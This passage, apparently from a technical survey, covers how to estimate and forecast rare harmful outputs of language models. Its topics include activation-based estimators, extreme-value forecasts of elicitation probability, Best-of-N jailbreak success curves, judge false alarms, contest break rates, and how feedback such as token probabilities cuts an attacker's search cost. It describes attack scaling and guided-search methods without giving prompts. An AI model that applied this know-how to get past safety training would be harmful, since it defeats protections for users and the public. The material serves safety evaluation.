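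The other two methods extrapolate from activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes an input, without searching for a bad input. The better one records the activations just before the output for n ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives n² artificial records, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. With 2¹⁶ real records there are 2³² combinations, enough to detect an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹. This works only if the two parts vary independently, which Wu and Hilton assume but cannot guarantee. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and uses the curve to estimate the chance that the gap closes.

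Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number every time. Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth pursuing, because search must fail in some cases. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen fingerprint, but anyone can estimate that fingerprint's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. A language model whose bad inputs were this well hidden would be safe from search.

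### How to score an estimate

The ranking of these methods depends on how one penalises errors. For each target, Wu and Hilton divided the true probability by the estimate to get a ratio r and charged a penalty of

r − ln r − 1.

The penalty is zero when the estimate is right. It is 6.7 when the estimate is ten times too low (r = 10) and 1.4 when it is ten times too high (r = 0.1), so overestimating is penalised less than underestimating by the same factor. The penalty for an estimate of exactly zero is infinite, and importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no bad input. To avoid infinite penalties, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

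Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not have those true probabilities, since they are what the developer is trying to find. Their replacement charges an estimate p of a true probability q

∫ from q to p of (t − q)·(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

with a weight that makes the same relative error cost about the same at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the balance between errors: at 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low cost about the same, and larger values punish low estimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the rule reduces to the one Wu and Hilton used. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that an estimator minimises its expected penalty by giving its honest best estimate.

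Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If the chance of reaching each level from the one before is 1 in 10, the chance of reaching level 9 is 10⁻⁹, but each step is easy to measure. The level is how close the target token comes to having the highest score. The method starts with a population of activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. It discards those furthest from the target, copies the survivors, and makes random changes to the copies without letting them fall below the current level. It repeats this until the target token has the highest score, then multiplies the shares that survived each round to estimate the event's probability.

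On the same benchmark, unadjusted importance sampling estimates were often zero for the rarest targets. Under the balanced penalty, splitting beat all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombining activations on the two-layer model. When low estimates were penalized much more than high ones, recombination beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about missing a catastrophe might therefore prefer recombination, but its overestimates might not suit one with a limited budget for investigating alarms.

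These results are for single tokens and random inputs in very small models. Even the "true" values are imprecise at the lowest probabilities. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 2³² samples contain only about four hits, giving a standard error of 48 per cent. The splitting method can also reach activations that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified limits on harmful behaviour.

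### Estimates for larger models

During 2026 several groups applied the same ideas to models that people use. Angell and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of a fixed query, counting any reply that a judge model classifies as harmful. They alter the target model's activations so that it complies more readily, sample replies from the altered model, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. On five open models this needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model. Estimating probabilities around 10⁻⁴ took about 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful replies.

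Angell and colleagues also had a language model write 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request to Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, the estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent after a rewording with much the same meaning. An estimate for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to how often users will get a harmful answer to that question. Estimating natural probability also requires a good sample of how people phrase things, which they leave to future work.

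Their method requires the model's weights and an altered copy of the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They repeatedly shift sampling effort towards unfinished replies whose activations suggest that they are heading for the rare event.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a splitting method that needs neither weights nor activations. They applied it to the closed models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. But on those models they measured excessively long replies, and they took the prompts from a mathematical construction instead of from users. They warn that the resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how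 often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

Comparing failure rates can reveal differences between models that ordinary test scores don't show. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates these rates on benchmarks that models have nearly mastered. It reports that the rates differed by up to a factor of 2.4 among models with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy.

### Forecasting from the highest scores

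All the sampling methods above produce the failures they are counting, or at least the activations behind them. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead predict failures at large scale from a small test in which none occurred. Their method rests on the fact that a query can come close to producing a harmful output without doing so. They measure each test query's elicitation probability p and convert it to a score,

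ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and can take any value, positive or negative. A probability of one in a billion has a score of about −3.0, one half scores 0.37, and 99 per cent scores 4.6. Any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so an extrapolation can never produce an impossible answer.

The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For a large family of distributions, those whose extremes follow the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S is nearly a straight line at high scores:

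log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores belong to this family. They take the ten highest scores in the test, fit a straight line to them by least squares, and extend it. The score that one query in n should exceed is the point where S = 1/n, which is

ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose a developer measures 999 queries. The method estimates that 1 query in 1,000 exceeds the highest score, −2.0, and that 1 in 100 exceeds the tenth highest, −2.5. If the other eight of the top ten scores lie on the line between these two, then a = −4.6 and b = −16.1, and each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the expected top score by 0.5.

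| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 90,000 | −1.0 | 6.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.0 | 69% | Forecast |

If the developer had sampled one reply to each test query, they would very probably have seen nothing harmful. The forecast is that the worst query among 90,000 will produce a harmful output about one time in 16.

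To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions for making each one. They used the scores of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models Anthropic trained them from. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, an approach they call the log-normal method.

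| | Straight line through the top ten scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, but their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method therefore usually works well but occasionally fails badly, and the developer cannot tell which has happened from the forecast alone. It tends to overestimate, which is safer than underestimating.

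The highest elicitation probability is not the only quantity that matters for accidents. Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the harmful output when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

As with the flat model, this chance can be high even when no single query is dangerous. The average error here was 1.3 orders of magnitude with 1,000 test queries, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

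Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, though the probabilities were much larger and so easier to measure. They also tested a case with no attacker, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under 100,000 different sets of instructions from imaginary businesses. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method.

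The tests used at most 90,000 queries for the highest probability and 500,000 for the aggregate risk. Jones and colleagues argue that going to billions takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. In the invented example, though, going that far means using data that span one power of ten to extend the line across six.

### Tests of the forecast in 2026

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on 85,601 real prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, taken from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The score measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, and for each one the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.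 This test was harsher than the original, since it used only 44 prompts to fit each line and the figures describe the worst size for each model. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the forecast's errors will be on the safe side, as they were in the first study.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to separate causes. Chance variation in the top scores tends to make the forecast too high when the line is fitted to ten points, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. If the true tail is curved, the straight line can make the forecast too high or too low. The most dangerous error comes from a rare type of query that the test set lacks. Suppose one query in 20,000 in the invented example used an unusual format with an elicitation probability of 90 per cent. The 999 test queries would have a 95 per cent chance of containing none,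 while 90,000 deployment queries would almost certainly contain at least one. The forecast of 6.2 per cent would then be too low by a factor of about 15, and evaluators could not detect the error from the test data.

Schwarzer and Niekum's forecast was too high on average, rather than too low, when they fitted the line to 5,000 prompts and used other measures of risk, such as the length of a reply. They suspect that these measures have a ceiling, which a straight line does not reflect.

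Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, examined whether tests can establish the shape of the tail, using toxicity scores for the output of four open models. In a trial with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input appeared to change the tail's shape substantially, and a standard check of fit did not detect a problem. With 30,000 prompts, the apparent change shrank by a factor of 30, to almost nothing. After Zhou corrected for the fact that toxicity scores cannot exceed 1, the tails of all four models were close to the Gumbel type. This result mildly supports the assumption behind the forecast, though on a different measure. The misleading result from 2,000 prompts also means that a test with ten points on a line is much too small to check the assumption on its own.

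Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with extreme value theory to predict the worst elicitation probability among queries they had not tested. They split their 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30 per cent to make the forecast, and found that it matched the other 70 per cent well. Their method removes the need to rely on one fixed harmful sentence, but the experiment gives little evidence about long extrapolations because the forecast covered a set only a little over twice the size of the one used to make it.

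Schwarzer and Niekum also fine-tuned a small model to make its risk easier to forecast, training it so that its highest scores would lie closer to the line fitted to a small test. On held-out toxic prompts, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about three, and the model otherwise changed very little. They caution that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, so a developer would need to check the model with other measurements.

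### Accidents, known attacks and new attacks

Jones and colleagues assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not change their queries in response to the model. The first assumption matters most in the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, with enough queries, the highest scores from two distributions can differ by any amount even if the distributions are almost identical by standard measures. An attacker who chooses each query based on the model's earlier replies breaks both assumptions. In the invented example, the developer cannot tell from a forecast of 6.2 per cent for the worst of 90,000 queries whether such an attacker would need 90,000 attempts or 20 to find a worse one.

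The assumptions are much more reasonable for accidents. Users with no bad intent don't search for failures, and next month's queries will mostly resemble last month's. Williams and colleagues found that flaws in the simulation contributed more to their largest errors than changes in what users asked. They calculate that without those flaws, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. New features or new kinds of users could still change the traffic, and the evidence covers only behaviours common enough to count. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probabilities after release, so the developer can update the forecast as the traffic changes.

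The forecasts can also be accurate for attackers who draw from a known pool, such as a published collection of jailbreaks or a particular program that generates them. The developer samples from that pool instead of from ordinary use, and the same mathematics applies. Jones and colleagues' misuse experiments were an example, since one generator with one instruction produced every query about a given substance. If a random draw from the pool succeeds with probability 10⁻⁴, an attacker who keeps drawing needs 10,000 attempts on average. That figure is an upper limit on the work factor, because an attacker who knows a better method will use it.

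## Repeated sampling: how success grows with the number of attempts

The simplest attacker makes small random changes to a harmful request, sends it, and starts again if the model refuses, without drawing on known jailbreaks or learning from the refusal. The method needs only black-box access and some way to recognise success. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) named it after N, the number of attempts, and measured how often it succeeds.

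The experiment used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each. When asked each request once in plain words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 (0.6 per cent), and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. The table gives the share of requests that led to a harmful answer after repeated attempts.

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
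|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

The models date from 2024 and earlier, so the percentages are now history, but researchers still argue about the shape of the curve.

Making 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost about $9, including the fee for the model that judged the replies, and succeeded on about half the requests. The $9 appears to cover the whole set of requests, because $9 per request would be 9 cents per attempt, far more than a short exchange with GPT-4o cost at the time. Increasing the number of attempts to 10,000 per request raised the total cost to $866 and the share of requests that succeeded to 89 per cent.

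When Hughes and colleagues resent inputs that had already succeeded, they got another harmful reply only about 20 per cent of the time overall. The rate was about 30 per cent for text inputs and 46 per cent for text sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacker had usually found an input with a much higher elicitation probability than the plain request, and then had some luck with the sampling.

Randomly altering the request contributed more to the attack's success than random variation in the model's output. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, sending 500 altered versions of each request succeeded for 24 per cent of requests, 3.5 times as many as sending the unaltered request 500 times. The attack still worked at temperature zero, where only the input varied, though its final success rate on text fell by between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

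Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate roughly followed

−log(ASR@N) = a·N^(−b),

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. They fitted a and b to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the result at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. For the models that broke most often, the forecasts were consistently too low.

### Why unequal requests give a power law

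Let p be the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds, averaged over the attacker's random changes. The chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p were the same for every request, each new round of attempts would succeed on the same fraction of the requests that had resisted so far, and soon almost none would be left.

Some requests are much harder to break than others, however. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts they took to break. The rankings for different models usually had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, so mostly the same requests were hard for every model. The numbers of attempts were also spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale: about as many requests broke after 10 to 100 attempts as after 100 to 1,000. If all requests had the same p, most would have broken in a fairly narrow range around 1/p attempts.

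Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe these differences with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is

f(p) = p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where α and β are positive numbers that set the shape and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average of p is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density climbs steeply towards p = 0, so many of the requests are very hard to break.

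The expected share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)ᴺ has the same effect as replacing β with β + N, so

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N the second bracket is close to N^(−α), which leaves a power law:

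1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α).

Easy requests succeed early, so those that remain are harder on average and the attacker's progress slows. After each remaining request has failed j times, the average chance that the next attempt succeeds has fallen from α/(α + β) to α/(α + β + j).

The next table compares two sets of requests with the same average p, 1 in 11. In the first set, p varies between requests, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues chose for a simulation and did not fit to any model. In the second set, every request has the same p.

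| Attempts | Broken, if all requests are equally hard | Broken, if requests are unequal | Average chance that the next attempt breaks a surviving unequal request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89.4% | 0.040% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95.8% | 0.0040% |

With unequal requests, cutting the unbroken share tenfold takes 10^(1/0.4), or about 316, times as many attempts. With equally hard requests it would take only 24 more attempts. A larger α makes the unbroken share fall faster. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one remark, but their own formula gives this direction.)

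The derivation uses only the shape of the Beta distribution near p = 0, because for large N the surviving requests are mostly those with p below about 1/N. Any distribution in which the share of requests with p below t is proportional to t^α, for small t, leads to the same power law. Such a distribution also leads to the formula of Hughes and colleagues once most requests have broken, because −log(1 − x) is close to x when x, the share of requests that survive, is small.

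All of this describes a whole set of requests. An attacker who wants the answer to one particular request needs 1/p attempts on average, where p is the chance that a single attempt at that request succeeds, and the attacker cannot infer p from the exponent.

### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

Feng and colleagues turned the derivation into a forecasting method called SABER. The evaluator makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The forecast starts from the measured success rate at n and extends it along the power law:

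ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α.

If 30 per cent of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 30 × 0.1^0.4, or about 12 per cent unbroken.

They compared this with the obvious alternative, which estimates p for each request as the share of attempts that succeeded and puts that into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If a request has no success in 100 attempts, this method estimates p as zero, so the predicted chance of success stays at zero however large N gets. But a request with a true p of 1 in 500 has an 82 per cent chance of no success in 100 attempts, and only a 14 per cent chance of none in 1,000.

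The test used the same 159 requests as Hughes and colleagues, with twelve combinations of three kinds of attack, two target models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automatic judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER forecast the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the obvious method. In the worst case, it forecast 82.5 per cent and the true figure was 88.6. SABER can also forecast how many attempts are needed to reach a given success rate. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, it forecast from 200 attempts that breaking 95 per cent of the requests would take 466 attempts per request, and the true figure was 484.

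The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts, so a developer who tests each attack only once may misjudge which is the greater threat. On GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text of a request succeeded less often with a single attempt than a model trained to write adversarial additions to the request. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken the trained model, and at 1,000 they had succeeded on 93 per cent of the requests, compared with 75 per cent for the trained model.

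These are good results, but the forecasts extend only from 100 attempts to 1,000. Feng and colleagues also stress that the fitted α and β are specific to the combination of requests, attack, model and judge. Like the forecasts of accidents in ordinary use, these forecasts can fail if the requests change.

### How judge errors accumulate

Studies on this scale rely on automatic judges. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless reply with probability f, then N harmless replies produce at least one false alarm with probability

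1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

If a judge wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless replies as harmful, the chance that it makes this mistake at least once is 9.5 per cent over 100 harmless replies, 63 per cent over 1,000 and more than 99.99 per cent over 10,000. A test that uses this judge and makes 10,000 attempts at each request could therefore count every request as broken, even if the model never produced anything harmful.

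Missed successes distort the results much less. A judge that overlooks half the harmful replies halves the measured p for every request, so an attack appears to need twice as many attempts as it does. With α = 0.4, the measured share of unbroken requests is then about a third too high.

To remove false alarms, Hughes and colleagues discarded flagged replies that were very short or merely restated the request, then read the rest themselves. But the search stopped at the first flagged reply and did not resume if a person later rejected it. They think this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened at high N. False alarms can therefore make an attack look stronger than it is if nobody checks them, or weaker if someone rejects them after the search has stopped.

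Judges also disagree about replies that aren't clear-cut. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored one kind of attack with two automatic judges. The results differed by up to 40 percentage points, and neither judge was consistently stricter. Success rates from papers that use different judges may therefore not be comparable.

False alarms can change the shape of the curve as well as its height. If they are equally likely on every request, no request can have an apparent p below f, and the unbroken share must eventually shrink at least as fast as (1 − f)ᴺ, an exponential that falls much faster than a power law.

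### Whether the curve is a power law

Two groups challenged the simple power law in 2026, for different reasons. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, sampled chat models from the Llama and OLMo families many times on AdvBench and other sets of harmful requests. They did this with the plain requests and again with an added text that an automated search had optimised to weaken refusals. Without the added text, or when its effect was weak, they found the familiar power law,

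1 − ASR@N ≈ C·N^(−ν).

When the effect was strong, the curve gained an exponential factor:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN).

Halder and colleagues trace the difference to the hardest requests. Let p_min be the lowest success probability any request can have. Then μ = −ln(1 − p_min), which is close to p_min when p_min is small. If some requests have success probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, p_min and μ are both zero and the power law continues indefinitely. If the added text gives even the hardest request a fixed, nonzero success probability, the exponential eventually dominates.

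Suppose an added text gives every attempt in the earlier example (α = 0.4, β = 4) an extra, independent 1 per cent chance of success. The unbroken share falls from 26 per cent to about 10 per cent after 100 attempts, and from 11 per cent to about 5 in a million after 1,000. Fewer than 230 further attempts would then cut it tenfold, whereas under the pure power law a tenfold cut would require multiplying the total number of attempts by 316.

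In their tests, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent sharply under attack, while the curve for a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law. They conclude that the curve's shape depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. To show how this could happen, they built a simplified mathematical model from the physics of disordered magnets. In this model, possible replies form clusters, some unsafe, and added text shifts probability towards the unsafe clusters. The exponential curve appears only when the shift is strong enough to affect every request.

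Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law has no fixed exponent to begin with, and that the exponential turn may come from using too few requests. Biroli also borrows from physics. A harmful reply has to get over a barrier, and each random change to the input selects a different height. Averaging over the changes gives each request an effective barrier E, with p = e^(−E). If E follows a bell curve across requests, with mean m and standard deviation s, then

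1 − ASR@N ≈ average of exp(−N·e^(−E)).

The steepness of this curve, which corresponds to α, approaches (ln N − m)/s² for large N, so it rises without limit as N grows. This happens because a bell curve of barriers contains fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so an attacker who makes many attempts runs out of them sooner.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, Biroli's fitted values are m = 4.40 and s = 1.76. These give an unbroken share of about 37 per cent after 100 attempts, 7 per cent after 1,000 and 0.4 per cent after 10,000. The share falls by a factor of 5 with the first tenfold increase in attempts and by a factor of 17 with the second. Under a power law with a fixed exponent, it would fall by the same factor both times.

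Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion weights, using up to 400 requests from AdvBench. The tests on two Qwen chat models went up to 10,000 attempts per request. When fitted to the first 100 attempts, the new formula predicted the share of requests still unbroken at larger budgets to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 on one Qwen model and almost 2 on the other. The measured steepness rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

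Some of that rise is consistent with the Beta model, whose steepness also starts low. Its steepness is roughly αN/(β + N). In the earlier example, this climbs from 0.08 at one attempt to 0.38 at 100 and then levels off at 0.4. The two accounts differ only in whether the steepness keeps rising once N is well above β. On the smaller Qwen model, their predictions differed only where the unbroken share fell below 1 in 1,000, which is less than half a request in a set of 400. The larger Qwen model is more informative because the predictions separated within a few hundred attempts.

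The results of Feng and colleagues offer some independent support for Biroli. Nine of their twelve forecasts for 1,000 attempts were too low, one was exact and two were too high. A curve that steepens would produce that pattern, but so could other errors in the fit. Most of Biroli's experiments used a less realistic attack, which added random noise to the model's internal representation of the input and so required access to the weights. A check that made random changes to the text instead gave results of the same form.

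The exponential turn has a simple explanation in a finite test set. With P requests, the unbroken share is an average of P separate exponentials. Once every other request has almost certainly broken, only the hardest remains, and the share becomes

(1 − p_min)ᴺ / P,

where p_min now belongs to the hardest request that happens to be in the set. Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the turn came later as the subsets grew. In those data, at least, the size of the set determined where the curve turned.

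This doesn't refute Halder and colleagues. Biroli's framework covers attacks that change the input independently each time, and Biroli says it does not describe the optimised added texts that Halder and colleagues tested. Both explanations also give the same formula for the end of the curve, because the smallest probability controls it in each. The question is whether that probability belongs to the model under attack or to the hardest of a few hundred requests.

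An evaluator could settle this by keeping one added text fixed and enlarging the set from a few hundred requests to 10,000. The turn should move to higher N as the set grows if it is an effect of the set's size, and stay where it is if the model has a true floor. If that floor is a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, a request at the floor has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of surviving 1,000 attempts, so we would expect fewer than one survivor among 10,000 requests. A dozen survivors would rule that floor out. Repeating the experiment without the added text would help to choose between the Beta model and Biroli's, if enough requests survived to show whether the steepness levels off.

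The evaluator would also need a reliable judge, because false alarms limit how low a success rate can be measured. Biroli's main judge, Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4 per cent of replies as unsafe, but in a blind check a person agreed with only 14 per cent of a sample of those flags. That implies false alarms on about 3.8 per cent of all replies. If they were equally likely on every request, 98 per cent of requests would be flagged at least once in 100 attempts, even if no reply were harmful. The HarmBench judge flagged only 0.3 per cent of the same replies, and the person agreed with 79 per cent of its flags.

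For the smaller Qwen model, the hardest request began to dominate at about 100 attempts when Granite Guardian was the judge. With the HarmBench judge, Biroli's fit put that point at about 20,000 attempts, which is 200 times as many and beyond the range of the experiment. Biroli repeated the forecasts twice, once with the HarmBench labels and once counting only replies that both judges flagged, and the new formula beat the alternatives both times. This makes the drifting exponent more credible, though the figures for how hard each model is to break depend heavily on the judge. Halder and colleagues used the language model Mistral 7B as their judge, so having people check the replies it flagged on the hardest requests would be an easy first test of their floor.

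An evaluator who extrapolates a fixed power law to thousands of attempts will probably underestimate the attacker's success, since both challenges make the unbroken share fall faster than the power law predicts. The error is small for forecasts of a few hundred attempts and grows with the number of attempts.

### What a break rate per attempt leaves out

Public safety results often give only the average success rate per attempt. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and holds public contests to break them, lists such rates for November 2026. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9 and 6.2 per cent.

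If every request had a 1.4 per cent chance of breaking at each independent attempt, 100 attempts would break

1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰ = 76 per cent

of them. If instead 1.4 per cent of the requests always broke and the rest never did, the figure after 100 attempts would still be 1.4 per cent. A Beta distribution with the same average and α = 0.4 gives about 46 per cent. The first figure is the highest possible for an attacker who repeats independent attempts of the same kind, because any inequality between requests leaves more of them unbroken. An attacker who learns from the replies could do better.

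Results from a Gray Swan contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026 suggest that successes do cluster, at least by attacker. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to a group of models and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8 per cent of messages. If each message succeeded independently at that rate, someone who sent 100 messages would have a 94 per cent chance of at least one break. But only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, achieved any, and they averaged 133 each. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, but differences in skill and choice of target probably account for much of the gap. Rates also varied between models, from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

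These rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. In the November contest, each user message was an attempt. In an earlier contest with the UK's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan divided the number of breaks by the number of chats. A chat can contain several messages, so the same conversations could give a much lower rate when each message is counted.

Zhang and colleagues measured how misleading a success rate per attempt can be. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, under two defences.

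| Defence | Attempts stopped | Successful attempts out of 10,000 (approximate) | Requests broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model checks each request itself before answering | 99.8% | 20 | 12 |
| A separate safety classifier screens each request | 95.6% | 440 | 10 |

By the usual measure, the first defence is about 20 times better than the classifier, but an attacker who kept trying succeeded on at least as many requests against it. Its few failures were scattered over many requests, whereas the classifier's were concentrated on a few. Zhang and colleagues attribute the scattering to how the model generates its safety verdict in the first defence. It samples the verdict randomly, like any other text, so each attempt produces a new verdict as well as a new answer.

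Their main warning to evaluators is that N draws count as N attempts only if they are "genuinely different attempts". Either the input must change at random, or the model or its defence must respond at random; otherwise the attacker is just repeating the same attempt.

Zhang and colleagues found this mistake in their own work. In one part of their experiment the input was fixed and the target model ran at a temperature of zero, so the 100 draws for each request were essentially a single attempt repeated. The mistake was easy to miss because every stored reply was a real reply from the model, and the usual formula still gave an answer. If k out of M stored draws succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N of them contains at least one success is

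1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 100 draws, the chance for a selection of 10 is 19 per cent. That is correct as a statement about the stored draws, but it describes an attacker only if the draws were separate attempts.

They fixed the problem by raising the temperature to 1 and rerunning everything. As a check, they also recommend counting the different replies among the N draws for each request and dividing by N. After the fix, the typical value was between 0.97 and 1. A low value calls for a closer look but doesn't prove an error, because a defence that blocks an attack may return the same refusal every time.

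Draws can also be partly independent, as when an attacker collects several replies to one altered version of a request before trying another. The replies share an input, so if that version works poorly, they are all likely to fail. In Biroli's fit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first few extra replies helped the attacker about as much as new versions did, and extra replies began to help less at around eight per version.

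## Guided search and reuse: how feedback and shared attacks lower the cost

An attacker who uses each reply to choose the next attempt may need far fewer attempts than one who samples at random and learns from a refusal only that the attempt failed. For example, a combination lock with ten dials of ten digits each has 10¹⁰ combinations, so a thief who tries them blindly may need ten billion tries. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can solve the dials one at a time, with at most ten tries for each, and open the lock within 100 tries.

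The work falls from 33 bits to less than 7. An eleventh dial would multiply the work by ten for a thief who can't hear the clicks, but add only ten tries for one who can. The number of dials is therefore a good security parameter only if the lock is silent.

Clicks help the thief even when they are unreliable. Suppose a dial clicks on 60 per cent of tries at the right digit and 40 per cent of tries at a wrong one. The thief can keep trying one digit until clicks outnumber silences by 18, or the reverse. He needs about 90 tries per digit and misjudges about one digit in 1,500. Testing all 100 digits takes about 9,000 tries, with at most a 7 per cent chance of any mistake.

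The thief saves work only because a click reveals partial progress. If the lock clicked only when all ten dials were right, the thief would again need up to ten billion tries. The kind of access an attacker has to a language model determines how much partial progress they can see.

### Four kinds of feedback

In the earlier example, the model's refusing start scored 10 points above its complying start, so the complying start came up about 45 times in a million. A change to the input that narrows the gap to 9.5 points raises this to 75 in a million. An attacker who can see token probabilities notices the improvement after querying each version once. An attacker who sees only text would need about a million replies to each version to be confident that the change helped.

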